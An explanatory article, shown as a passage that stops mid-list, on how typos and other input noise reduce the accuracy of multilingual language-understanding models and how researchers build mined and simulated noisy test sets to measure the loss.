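# How input noise lowers the accuracy of multilingual language-understanding models, and how the loss is measured

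## Tasks, models, kinds of noise and the basic measurement

Input noise is any unintended change in the text a model receives, such as typos, misspellings, wrong word forms, missing accents and wrong capitalization. Multilingual language-understanding models sort or label text in many languages. Researchers mostly test them on clean sentences, although users make errors when they type. To measure how much these errors lower accuracy, researchers take a test set with known answers, add errors to its sentences, and compare the same model's scores on the clean and noisy versions.

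*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) gives the example of a voice-assistant request, "I want to hear the album Suites & Sweets", which a model classified correctly until "hear" was changed to "thear". Errors in the German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish versions of the request also led to wrong predictions. Spanish "excuchar" (for "escuchar") is not a word, whereas French "veut" (for "veux") and German "hörten" (for "hören") are real-word errors, which produce another valid word. A spell-checker that only looks words up would miss both real-word errors. These examples were selected because they failed, and most noisy requests in that dataset were still classified correctly.

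### Four tasks and their datasets

Intent classification gives a whole request one label for what the user wants done. In *End-to-End Slot Alignment and Recognition for Cross-Lingual NLU*, Xu, Haider and Mansour (2020) use the example "show departures from atlanta for american", whose intent is *flight*. Slot labelling tags each word in the request. Here "atlanta" gets the tag B-fromloc.city_name, "american" gets B-airline_name, and the other four words get O. B marks the first word of a slot, I marks any later words in the same slot, and O marks words outside any slot.

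Named-entity recognition uses the same kind of tags to find people, places and organisations. In the made-up sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris", the correct tags are B-PER, I-PER, O, O and B-LOC. In natural language inference, the task is to determine whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) gives the pair "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", labelled *entailment*.

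Intent classification and natural language inference are therefore sentence-level tasks, with one label per input, and researchers score them by accuracy. Slot labelling and entity recognition are token-level tasks, with a label for every word. Accuracy would flatter a tagger, since most words carry the tag O and a model could earn a high score by finding nothing. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labelled stretches that are correct) and recall (the share of the true stretches that the model found):

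F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MultiATIS++, one of four datasets that recur in this literature, consists of requests about air travel. Xu and colleagues created it by extending the older English ATIS corpus and its Hindi and Turkish versions to nine languages. They asked the translators to keep the hesitations and repetitions of speech. Most of the languages have 18 intents and 84 slot types. The intents are very unevenly distributed. According to *Self-Attention Networks for Intent Detection* (2020), *flight* accounts for about 73.8% of the English ATIS training data, so a model could get a fairly good intent score there while understanding little.

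SNIPS contains English requests to a voice assistant, divided almost equally among seven intents such as PlayMusic, GetWeather and BookRestaurant. The robustness studies do not all use the same translations of it. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues machine-translated the English text and used only the intent labels. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) uses MultiSNIPS, which covers English, Spanish, French and Hindi and also has slot labels. Machine translation can introduce errors of its own. In the Hindi version of the album request, half the title has become the Hindi word for confectionery, and the verb does not agree with "I". A "clean" test set is therefore one without *added* errors, though it may still contain errors from translation.

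The entity-recognition data come from WikiANN, a collection of Wikipedia text with tags for persons, places and organisations. Its sentences are short, averaging six to nine words in the languages that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested. The inference pairs come from XNLI, which has 7,500 in each of 15 languages. Professional translators produced the non-English versions, and Conneau and colleagues copied the labels over from English. To check that the labels still held, two bilingual annotators relabelled a sample, and they matched the reference label on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. The small gap suggests that translation changed few labels, but the annotators disagreed with the reference on roughly one pair in seven even without added noise.

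### Models and fine-tuning

The models here first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting missing pieces of it, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then adapts them to one task. In the version that Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, describe, the researcher takes the pretrained network, attaches a small classification layer, and trains both together on labelled examples. Xu and colleagues write out the last step. The network turns each piece of the input into a vector h, with an extra marker at position 0 that stands for the sentence as a whole, and the intent probabilities are

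p(intent) = softmax(W·h₀ + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. For slots the formula is the same with a separate W and b, applied to the vector of each word in turn. An intent classifier can in principle get by without the misspelt word, while a slot labeller has to put a tag on it.

Pretraining differs by type of network. An encoder learns to fill in masked words and can use the text on both sides of the gap. A decoder learns to predict the next token and sees only what comes before it. An encoder-decoder joins the two, with one half reading the input and the other writing an output text. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues compared all three types:

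| Model | Type | Parameters | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | encoder | 179 million | WordPiece |
| XLM-R (base) | encoder | 279 million | SentencePiece |
| mT5 (five sizes) | encoder-decoder | 300 million to 13 billion | SentencePiece |
| Falcon-7B | decoder | 7 billion | byte-level BPE |
| BLOOM-7B | decoder | 7 billion | byte-level BPE |

BLOOM does not support German or Turkish, and Falcon has no scores for Hindi or Turkish, so their averages cover fewer languages than those of the other models.

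The choice of training languages matters as much as the choice of model. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which Cooper Stickland and colleagues used, the researcher fine-tunes a model on labelled data in one language, usually English, and tests it in others. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues instead shuffled together the training data of all their test languages, so every model saw labelled examples in each. On clean English XNLI, mBERT scores 82.0 with zero-shot transfer and 82.55 with the mixed training data. On clean Hindi, it scores 60.5 and 69.90 respectively. Zero-shot models thus often start from a lower clean score outside English.

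### How a typo reaches the model

Each of these models uses a tokeniser to cut the text into strings from a fixed vocabulary, then looks up a vector for each string. With subword tokenisation, the vocabulary contains character strings that were frequent in some body of text, so common words usually stay whole and rare ones are split. mBERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, takes the longest string in its vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the rest of the word.

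A misspelling of a common word is usually a rare string. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that mBERT's tokeniser keeps "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The input then no longer contains the vector for "doctor". Sometimes a piece adds a meaning of its own, as in *Noisy Text Data* (2020), where "natuee", a typo for "nature", is split into "nat", "##ue" and "##e". A misplaced space can break up two words at once. mBERT splits the Turkish "gün sayısı" (number of days) into two tokens, but "güns ayısı" into four.

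Typos also lengthen the input. When Tang and colleagues added simulated typos to English inference pairs at a rate of 40%, the token sequences of BERT, the English relative of mBERT, grew by 29.1%. A byte-level model such as ByT5 has no learned vocabulary, so it represents "doctor" and "doctro" as the same six letters in a different order. Researchers disagree about whether splitting misspelled words into more tokens causes the loss of accuracy or only accompanies it.

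### Kinds of noise

The simplest way to sort errors is by the unit they change. Spelling research has long used four character edits, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists as insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition. "Thear" is an insertion, "excuchar" a substitution and "doctro" a transposition. The noisy flight requests of Cooper Stickland and colleagues include a deletion, "entr" for Spanish "entre". Other errors swap a whole word. The same requests contain French "à Memphis" ("to Memphis") where the writer meant "de Memphis" ("from Memphis").

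Errors also have different causes. A writer may hit the wrong key, not know a spelling, or get the grammar wrong. Someone in a hurry may leave out accents (Spanish "mas" for "más"), type Turkish with English letters ("icin" for "için"), or leave caps lock on. Some causes exist only in certain writing systems. People who type Japanese enter the sound of a word and then pick the characters, so they can pick 依然 ("still") instead of 以前 ("before") because both are read *izen*.

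It is often impossible to tell from a text why the writer got a word wrong. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the correct form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Writing "veut" for "veux" in French could be either, because the two forms sound alike. Noise is also loosely defined. Cooper Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that their "realistic noise" includes synonyms and other variation that isn't incorrect.

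All of this noise is accidental and can fall on any word, whereas someone chooses an adversarial change because it fools the model. *Adv-BERT* (2020) measured the difference using BERT on English film-review sentiment. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo per review in a randomly chosen word. It was 69.0% when the typo was in the word to which the model was most sensitive, and 91.7% when it was in the least sensitive word. A single typo per review therefore lowered accuracy by about 1 point or about 24, depending on the word, so an adversarial result is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary typing.

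Deliberate misspelling is only sometimes adversarial. Sperduti and Moreo point out that people disguise words to get abuse past a content filter, but also stretch out "wow" for emphasis.

### The absolute gap

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

absolute gap = clean score − noisy score

The basic measurement is the gap between a model's scores on clean and noisy text, given in percentage points for accuracy and F1 points for tagging. In experiments by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, mBERT's accuracy on English XNLI was 82.55% on the clean test set and 71.94% on the noisy version. That gap of 10.61 points means about 530 more wrong answers on the 5,010 pairs in the test set. Other studies use the same two scores but divide the gap by the clean score or compare error rates, which can change how models rank.

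The method isolates the effect of noise by using the same sentence pairs, reference labels and trained model in both runs and changing only the text. If a researcher instead compared accuracy on edited news with accuracy on social-media posts, topic, sentence length and difficulty would change along with spelling, and the researcher could not tell how much of the difference in accuracy was due to typos.

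Noise makes some correct predictions wrong and some wrong ones correct, and the gap between clean and noisy accuracy measures only the net loss. It can be negative. In zero-shot tests by Cooper Stickland and colleagues, XLM-R scored 69.7 on clean Hindi XNLI and 70.3 on the noisy version, and mBERT rose from 60.5 to 61.5. The noise was probably light enough for the two kinds of change to roughly cancel out, since errors do not help a model understand Hindi.

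Small gaps need similar care in interpretation. On English SNIPS, mBERT's accuracy fell from 99.07 to 98.29, a difference of 11 requests out of 1,400. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained each model two or three times and kept the run with the best clean performance, so their tables don't show how much a gap varies between training runs. Cooper Stickland and colleagues averaged five runs.

A gap is hard to interpret unless the original label still fits the altered text and the reader knows the noise rate, the share of words in the test set that were actually altered. Language experts who checked noisy XNLI sentences for Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that heavy noise could change the correct answer. Cooper Stickland and colleagues aimed for a noise rate of only about 5% on XNLI, and mBERT's English score fell from 82.0 to 77.9, a gap of 4.1 points. The worked example used the same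 model and task and had nearly the same clean score, but its noise rate was 14% and its gap was 10.61 points, more than twice as large. The amount of noise is the most obvious explanation, though the training set-ups and lists of errors also differed. Some of the 10.61 points may also come from pairs whose label no longer fit.

### Why fine-tuned encoders still matter in 2026

mBERT dates from 2018, and it may seem odd to study its typing problems when far larger models will label text on request. For tagging, at least among models that run on modest hardware, the old encoders have held up well. Mahesh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER*, compared the two kinds on Naamapadam, an entity-recognition dataset for eleven Indian languages. They fine-tuned every model on 5,000 sentences per language and counted an entity as correct only if its start,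 end and type all matched. In Hindi, mBERT reached a precision of 0.713 and a recall of 0.641, hence an F1 of 0.675, and XLM-R matched that F1. The best generative model, Gemma-2-2B, got 0.520 with roughly ten times the parameters. The encoders won in ten of the eleven languages. The exception was Assamese, where the full test set has only 51 sentences.

Part of the reason is that a generative model has to write its tags out as text, which it sometimes does incorrectly. Between 18% and 34% of the errors that Mahesh and colleagues sampled from the decoder models were badly formed tag sequences, while the encoders had none. Encoders are therefore also convenient for noise research, since a lower score on noisy text is unlikely to come from a formatting failure.

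The comparison used only clean text and included no generative model with more than 3 billion parameters, so the result does not cover noisy text or the large commercial systems. It supports the narrower point that small encoders remain a sensible choice for tagging on a limited budget. Researchers also still use these encoders for comparison. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues included mBERT and XLM-R as their multilingual reference models, and the two had the highest average accuracy outside English on both cross-lingual tests in their main comparison.

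## Noisy test sets made from errors people really made

Researchers can add real errors to a clean test set by copying them from records of corrections people have made. For example, when someone changes "recieve" to "receive" in a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia keeps both versions. A researcher can then replace "receive" with "recieve" in any test sentence that contains it. Errors copied in this way are called mined noise.

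The best reason to collect real errors is that people make errors that no rule about keyboards would produce. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected German errors from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing, and examined about 40 by hand. About 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut", since German speakers pronounce a final d like a t. Another 32% left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The study's artificial noise produced neither type, because it only swapped letters, scrambled them or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard. A rule that deletes random letters would be easy to add, but errors of sound are harder because they need separate rules for each language.

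Some errors look unlike the intended word. Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues (2020), in *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia’s Revision History*, give the example of 貼り付け ("paste") written instead of 磔 ("crucifixion"). Both are read *harituke*, but they share no characters, so a series of single-character slips would not naturally turn one into the other.

The mix of errors also varies between languages, so error rules written for English would miss most of the following examples. The language experts who examined noisy sentences for Cooper Stickland and colleagues found wrong prepositions in French and German, such as "im Mittwoch" for "am Mittwoch" ("on Wednesday"). In Hindi, a writer can wrongly separate a joined character, which turns स्कूल ("school") into सकउल. Chinese was the only language in which the experts found confusions between words that sound alike, such as 洛杉机 for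 洛杉矶 ("Los Angeles"), and Turkish was the only one in which they found native letters replaced by English ones.

### From Wikipedia revisions to a dictionary of errors

Cooper Stickland and colleagues started from successive revisions of the same article and split each revision into sentences. They kept a pair of sentences, one from each revision, if it met three conditions:

- both sentences had between 2 and 120 tokens
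- the sentences differed by fewer than five tokens
- the edit distance between them, meaning the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, was within 30% of the shorter sentence

These limits removed sentences that an editor rewrote, where it would be hard to tell which word replaced which. A program then compared the sentences in each remaining pair and extracted the words that changed. Because many Wikipedia edits update a date or a figure, the team discarded word pairs in which either word was only a number or punctuation. According to the main text, the two words had to be at least one edit apart. An appendix mentions a two-character criterion, so the upper limit was presumably two.

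The result is a dictionary that lists, for each correct word, the wrong forms and how often each occurred. The Spanish entry for "de" ("of" or "from") looks like this:

| Replacement for "de" | Share |
|---|---|
| del | 0.52 |
| se | 0.32 |
| do | 0.10 |
| dë | 0.04 |
| en | 0.02 |

When the procedure alters "de", it draws a replacement according to these shares. "Vuelos de Boston" ("flights from Boston") would become "vuelos del Boston" about half the time, which is ungrammatical but easy to understand. One time in fifty it would become "vuelos en Boston" ("flights in Boston"), which is correct Spanish but changes the meaning. "Del", "se" and "en" are ordinary Spanish words and together make up 86% of the entry.

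Edit distance works badly for Chinese and Japanese, where many words have only one or two characters and a single edit can produce an unrelated word. For Chinese, Cooper Stickland and colleagues therefore collected words with the same pronunciation, ignoring tone, but different characters. They also added some synonyms, but left out nouns, verbs and adverbs to try to avoid large changes in meaning. For Japanese, they took sentence pairs with the same reading from the dataset of Tanaka and colleagues. They describe this part of the work as largely trial and error.

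### Putting the errors into sentences

Belinkov and Bisk had replaced every word for which they had an error. Their German list covered only 1,344 words, but common words recur so often that it altered 40% of the words in the test text. Few people type that badly. Cooper Stickland and colleagues instead set a limit for each sentence:

number of altered words = between 1 and min(4, p × L)

L is the number of words in the sentence and p is the requested noise rate. The procedure keeps the word order and picks words to alter at random, skipping any that are not in the dictionary, until it has altered enough words.

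To choose the noise rate p, the team asked language experts to rate noisy flight requests from MultiATIS++. The experts were Amazon employees who spoke the language fluently and had advanced degrees in linguistics or language processing. The team told them to imagine a user looking for flight information by text chat, who might be in a hurry, careless or not a native speaker. For each language, the experts first rated 45 requests, 15 at each of three noise rates (5%, 10% and 20%), without knowing the rate of any request. They judged whether each request was realistic, moderately realistic or unrealistic, what kinds of noise it contained, and whether its intent and slot labels were still correct. The team then picked the most realistic rate for each language and had the experts rate 60 more requests, for a total of 75 at that rate.

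Cooper Stickland and colleagues wanted at least 95% of the requests to be realistic:

| Language | Word pairs in dictionary | Requested rate | Rated realistic | Kept for MultiATIS++? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 210,000 | 10% | 96.9% | yes |
| French | 270,000 | 10% | 95.4% | yes |
| Hindi | 40,000 | 5% | 95.4% | yes |
| German | 330,000 | 20% | 94.5% | yes |
| Japanese | 50,000 | 10% | 92.3% | no |
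| Chinese | 10,000 | 10% | 86.2% | no |

German stayed in although it fell just short of the cut-off. With 75 ratings, German and Japanese differ by fewer than two sentences, which could easily be due to chance. The true share for French could plausibly lie anywhere from about 88% to 98%. The case against the Chinese data is stronger because the Chinese dictionary was the smallest, which made the errors repetitive, and according to an appendix the experts found even 5% noise unrealistic.

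The Turkish flight requests had a different problem. They already lacked many of the accents and other marks that Turkish spelling needs, so an expert could not tell the added errors from the original ones. The team dropped Turkish from MultiATIS++ but kept it for entity recognition and inference. English also has a noisy version, but the paper gives no realism figure for it.

This check is the best evidence that any of the mined test sets resemble real typing, but its coverage is limited. The team applied the rates from the flight requests to MultiSNIPS and WikiANN, reasoning that the sentence lengths and tasks were similar. They did not report how often the intent and slot labels remained correct. Changing a word in a city name could considerably affect slot labelling, and one of the French requests that the experts judged unrealistic had "Son Diego" for "San Diego".

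### Why inference pairs got less noise

Cooper Stickland and colleagues chose the 5% rate for XNLI after a separate check. The experts found 15% of the examples unrealistic at a 10% rate and 27% at a 20% rate. One reason was that the premise, the first sentence of an inference pair, is usually much longer than a flight request, so the same rate puts more errors into it.

The other reason was that noise could make the labels wrong. In a made-up pair, "He is now a doctor" entails "He is a doctor", but changing one letter to turn "now" into "not" makes the pair a contradiction. A model that then correctly answers *contradiction* is marked wrong because the reference label is still *entailment*. Noise is less likely to change the correct label in intent classification, since a request to book a restaurant usually remains one after a word or two has changed. In natural language inference, a small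 word such as "not", "all" or "before" often decides the label.

### WikiTypo

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues built a second collection, WikiTypo, partly because corporate policies kept them from getting the earlier noisy test sets. They compared the words editors had removed from 320,000 Wikipedia pages with the words editors had added. They put a pair in the dictionary if the two words were one edit apart, had at least two characters each and contained no special characters.

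The dictionaries are much smaller than those of Cooper Stickland and colleagues. English has 9,370 pairs where the earlier dictionary had about 130,000, and Turkish has 4,060 against about 250,000. To add noise, the team set two limits, r = 0.2 for the share of words to alter and m = 4 for the maximum number in one input. They then counted how many words had actually changed, which Cooper Stickland and colleagues did not report:

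| Language | Pairs in WikiTypo | Noise rate, XNLI | Noise rate, SNIPS | Noise rate, WikiANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,370 | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| German | 15,000 | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| Spanish | 8,200 | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| French | 14,900 | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Hindi | 3,300 | 9% | 9% | none made |
| Turkish | 4,060 | 15% | 15% | 11% |

All of these rates are below the 20% requested. On XNLI, the limit of four altered words explains much of the difference. English pairs average 27 words, so the limit allows just under 15%. Hindi pairs average 31 words, so it allows about 13%, but the measured rate was only 9%. The small Hindi dictionary probably accounts for the rest, since the procedure can't alter a word that isn't in it.

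A low rate also means that part of the "noisy" test set is clean. The Hindi version of SNIPS has 1,400 requests and 1,239 altered words, so at least 161 requests contain no error. English WikiANN has 8,214 altered words in 10,000 sentences, so at least 1,786 sentences are unchanged. A model's score on such a set combines its results on noisy and clean sentences, so the gap is smaller than it would be if every sentence had an error.

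The dictionary affects which words change as well as how many. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used a program to label the parts of speech of the altered words in XNLI. Nouns and verbs made up about 45% of them in English but 34% in Spanish, where determiners (words such as "el" and "la") made up 16%. Two languages with the same noise rate could therefore lose different amounts of information.

The noise in the WikiANN column comes from a program that imitates keyboard slips. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used it instead of mined errors because some WikiANN sentences have only two or three words, mostly names, and misspelled names are rare in the WikiTypo dictionary. This was a sensible choice, but it means their entity-recognition results apply to simulated noise, even though the paper's title refers to real-world noisy data. Cooper Stickland and colleagues used their mined dictionaries for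 WikiANN, so the two sets of entity-recognition results come from different kinds of error.

### The same sentence under both rules

The two procedures look alike on paper, with the same limit of four words. On an inference pair of 27 words they give very different results:

| | Cooper Stickland and colleagues | Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requested rate | 5% | 20% |
| Rate × length | 0.05 × 27 = 1.35 | 0.2 × 27 = 5.4 |
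| After the limit of four | 1.35 | 4 |
| Altered words | about 1 | 4 |
| Noise rate | about 4% | about 15% |

The left-hand column lists "about 1" because the paper doesn't explain whether to round 1.35 down to one altered word or up, which would allow a second. The right-hand column is close to the measured average of 3.8 altered words per pair in the noisy English XNLI set.

Target noise rates of 5% and 10% produce nearly the same amount of noise in short requests. Cooper Stickland and colleagues altered at least one word per request, so a ten-word request got one altered word, an actual rate of 10%, at either target. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues altered 1.3 words per English SNIPS request on average. The target rate is therefore a poor guide to how noisy a test set is, and comparing two studies requires the number of altered words per example.

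The heavier noise in WikiTypo's version of XNLI again raises doubt about whether the labels are still correct. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried a 20% rate, their rule allowed at most four altered words in a sentence of this length, and experts found 27% of the examples unrealistic. WikiTypo's English pairs nearly always have four altered words. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues report no human check of realism or labels, so nobody knows how many of their noisy pairs still have the correct label. There is less doubt about SNIPS, because each request has about one altered word and the intent rarely depends on it.

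### Which errors an edit history contains

An error gets into a mined dictionary only if the writer missed it and somebody else later noticed it, so many errors are left out. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded the keystrokes of people describing pictures and used the backspace key to find errors that the typists had fixed while typing. They compared 44,104 such English errors with 10,608 common misspellings from Wikipedia and a spelling website.

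Wrong letters were the most common type of error that typists caught, while missing letters were the most common in the lists of misspellings. Typists tended to catch errors at the beginning or end of a word and miss those in the middle. They also noticed a wrong consonant ("eazy") more readily than a wrong vowel ("visable"). Someone who sends a chat message without rereading it will leave in many errors that a Wikipedia contributor would have fixed before saving. Mined noise probably has too few of these errors, although it may suit users who reread what they type.

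Errors that nobody noticed are missing too. They may matter least to human readers, but they could still lower a model's accuracy.

### Corrections that are not corrections

Wikipedia's edit histories also mix typo fixes with new information, altered information and vandalism, as Hagiwara and Mita (2019) point out in *GitHub Typo Corpus*. They instead collected changes from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and documentation, choosing those whose description included the word "typo". This gave them more than 350,000 edits in over 15 languages.

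Even there, the label was often wrong. Fluent speakers sorted 200 edits in each of English, Chinese and Japanese, and about a third changed the meaning of the text. One Chinese edit changed a single character, turning 输入 ("input") into 输出 ("output"). Hagiwara and Mita found that a simple classifier could separate typos from changes of meaning with an F1 of about 0.9. It used only the size of the edit, whether only numbers had changed, and how much more probable the new text was under a language model. The descriptions of the two multilingual Wikipedia pipelines don't include a step like this.

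Both pipelines broadly follow the method of Tanaka and colleagues, who filtered more strictly. They removed edits that other editors had reversed, changes between accepted spellings, and changes that a language model scored as implausible corrections. This cut 1.87 million candidate pairs to about 527,000. They then showed a sample to crowdworkers, ten for each pair, without revealing which sentence was the corrected one. The workers confirmed as real corrections 88.8% of the edits that removed extra characters, 83.0% of the substitutions, 77.6% of the edits that added missing characters, and 69.8% of the changes of kanji (the Chinese characters used in Japanese). The true shares may be somewhat higher, because many workers accepted casual forms that are wrong in formal writing, and judging kanji takes some expertise.

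Tanaka and colleagues limited ordinary typos to one edit because pairs that differed by more edits were increasingly likely to be changes of content. This supports WikiTypo's one-edit limit over the earlier pipeline's apparent limit of two. But one edit can still turn "now" into "not", and the limit may not have worked as described in every language. In the Hindi version of the album request, और ("and") became रख ("keep"), which is two edits away.

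*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), a study of English question answering, used none of these filters. The researchers replaced whole Wikipedia passages with later revisions that still contained the answer. Some edits updated facts or were vandalism, but many were copy-editing or added detail, so the "perturbed" passage was often the better written one. The researchers then took 210 cases in which at least one model had gone from a right answer to a wrong one, and asked people whether the right answer could still be found. In 86% of the cases it could. In the other 14%, the edit had spoiled the question, so the model was not clearly at fault. The 2026 version of the study, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, uses the term "natural context variation", which describes such edits better than "noise" does.

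The dictionary method avoids most of this by copying single words, but it can't distinguish an error from a change of mind when both involve only one word. It also puts the word in a new sentence, where the swap may not be an error. An editor who changed "en" to "de" may have corrected a real mistake in the original article, but the same swap in a flight request may produce a correct sentence about a different flight.

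### Encyclopaedia articles and chat messages

Most people do not use the language of an encyclopaedia with a voice assistant or a booking system. *MTNT* (2018), a collection of noisy text for testing machine translation, counts profanities and emojis as noise alongside spelling and grammar errors. Few profanities or emojis would appear in a dictionary of Wikipedia corrections. However, spelling errors were the most common type of noise in the English and French test sets, followed by grammar errors, and mined dictionaries cover these two types best.

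Wikipedia's editors also correct things that are normal in conversation. In the data of Tanaka and colleagues, the most frequent fix for a missing character, at 13.3% of that category, changed る (*ru*) to いる (*iru*), which restores a sound that Japanese speakers often drop in casual speech. A dictionary built from such edits would add ordinary informal Japanese to a test set as noise. That could still be a useful test, since users write this way, but a lower score would reflect trouble with informal language rather than with typos.

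The experts who worked for Cooper Stickland and colleagues judged whether each sentence could plausibly come from a chat user, which partly answers this objection. But a test set can pass that check on every sentence and still have the wrong proportions of errors, such as too many swapped prepositions and too few missing letters. Checking the proportions would require comparing the mined errors with a sample of real chat messages, and neither team did this.

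## Noisy test sets made by simulating errors

A dictionary of mined errors can alter only the words it lists. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) applied French, German and Czech error lists at the maximum possible rate and altered only 20–50% of the tokens, depending on the language. A program that simulates errors by swapping letters or removing accents can alter almost any word, including rare names, which is why Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used one for their entity-recognition data.

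Simulation also gives the researcher more control. Mined errors come in whatever mix Wikipedia's editors corrected, so if a model loses five points, it is hard to tell which errors caused the loss. With a simulator, the researcher can add only wrong capitals, measure the gap, and then repeat the test with only missing accents. The same program works on any labelled dataset in a language it supports, and it can make any number of noisy versions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) generated their noisy Korean exam questions three times with different random choices to check whether it matters which parts of a text the errors hit. The average accuracy of each of their four models changed by at most 0.07 points.

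Programs that simulate errors can make ones that people would not. Two multilingual simulators try to avoid this. KaziText takes the frequency of each type of error from corrected writing, and MulTypo imitates how people type on a keyboard.

### KaziText

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, built KaziText from collections of corrected writing in Czech, English, German and Russian. Most of the writers were learning the language, but the English and Czech collections also include native speakers. For every error, an annotator had marked the wrong stretch of text, its correction and the type of error. By counting these records, the team estimated how often writers make each of eight types of error:

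| Type of error | What KaziText does | Used on labelled words? |
|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | removes accents from single letters or a whole sentence | yes |
| Casing | changes capital and small letters | yes |
| Spelling | adds, removes, replaces or swaps letters ("wrong" → "worng"), or substitutes a similar word ("break" → "brake") | yes |
| Prefixes and suffixes | changes word forms ("do" → "doing") | yes |
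| Punctuation | adds, removes or replaces marks | no |
| Spaces | adds or removes spaces | no |
| Word order | reorders neighbouring words | no |
| Common phrases | makes other frequent changes ("a lot of" → "many") | no |

The last type captures language-specific errors, such as "a" in place of "the" in English, without hand-written rules.

Each group of writers has its own set of error probabilities, called a profile. To make a noisy test set, the researcher chooses a profile and the share of words to edit, and KaziText scales the probabilities to match. For example, Czech native students make errors in 5.8% of words. If the researcher chooses 11.6%, every type of error becomes about twice as likely and the mix of types stays the same. KaziText also draws a separate error rate for each sentence, based on how much the rate varied between sentences in the original writing, so some sentences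 get many errors and others few or none. The mining procedures of Cooper Stickland and colleagues and of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues instead set the same target rate for every sentence.

Only the first four types leave the number of words and their boundaries unchanged, which matters when every word has a label. Suppose a slot-labelling test contains "flights from atlanta", with one tag for each of its three words. If a stray space turns "atlanta" into "at lanta", there are four words but only three tags, and the researcher must decide how to tag the new piece before scoring the model's answer. Náplava and colleagues therefore used only the first four types for grammatical tagging. For entity recognition, they did the same inside names but allowed all eight types elsewhere, where an extra word can be tagged as outside any name. This restriction makes token-level tests somewhat artificial,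 since people do put stray spaces in names.

### How much noise is realistic

The corrected texts also show how often people make errors, and the answer varies a great deal:

| Language | Writers | Words with errors |
|---|---|---|
| English | native students | 4.7% |
| Czech | native students | 5.8% |
| Russian | learners and heritage speakers | 6.4% |
| English | learners, three collections | 6.6%, 11.5% and 11.7% |
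| Czech | native speakers in web discussions | 15.6% |
| German | learners | 16.8% |
| Czech | Romani children and teenagers | 20.3% |
| Czech | learners | 22.1% |

The highest rate is nearly five times the lowest. Elsewhere in the paper, Náplava and colleagues give somewhat different figures, such as 27.1% for Czech learners and 6.4% for Czech native students, but the range is similarly wide. These rates count errors in grammar and wording as well as typing slips. A researcher who calls a noise rate realistic therefore has to say which group of writers it represents. A rate of 5% would suit an English-speaking student's essay but would be far too low for someone learning Czech.

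The choice of error rate matters because the loss grows with it. Náplava and colleagues tested systems for grammatical tagging, entity recognition and Czech-to-English translation on text with up to 30% of its tokens edited, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. Relative performance (the noisy score divided by the clean score) fell roughly linearly as the error rate rose.

If each additional error lowers accuracy by about the same amount, a researcher can roughly compare gaps measured at different noise rates by dividing each gap by its noise rate. For mBERT on English XNLI, this gives about 0.8 points for each 1% of words altered in the experiments of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, and between 0.8 and 1.0 in those of Cooper Stickland and colleagues. Adjusting for the amount of noise therefore removes most of the difference between the two gaps.

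### Amount and type

Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types, because performance fell at similar rates as noise increased for groups of writers who make different kinds of error. In grammatical tagging, the decline was similar for learners of Czech and learners of English. In translation, it was similar for native Czech speakers and learners of Czech.

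Wrong capitals and missing accents were exceptions. Wrong capitals did unusual damage to entity recognition because a capital letter is often the best sign of a name. Putting whole test sets into lower case reduced F1 by more than 30 points in English and Czech, but only from 82.65 to 73.61 in German. German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter is weaker evidence that a word is a name. Removing all accents, as many Czechs do when writing informally, lowered the translation system's BLEU score by about 10 points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

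The conclusion holds best for mixtures of errors like those real writers make. Every profile combines several types of error, and an unusually harmful type has less effect when it is a small part of the mix. A test set with only one type of error could give a very different result from another with the same noise rate, as the lower-case experiment shows.

### MulTypo

KaziText needs a large body of corrected writing, which many languages lack. MulTypo, the simulator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is based on keyboard layouts instead. It covers twelve languages, including Armenian, Bengali, Georgian and Tamil. Adding another language requires only its keyboard layout and some typing conventions.

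MulTypo adds errors to a text in five steps:

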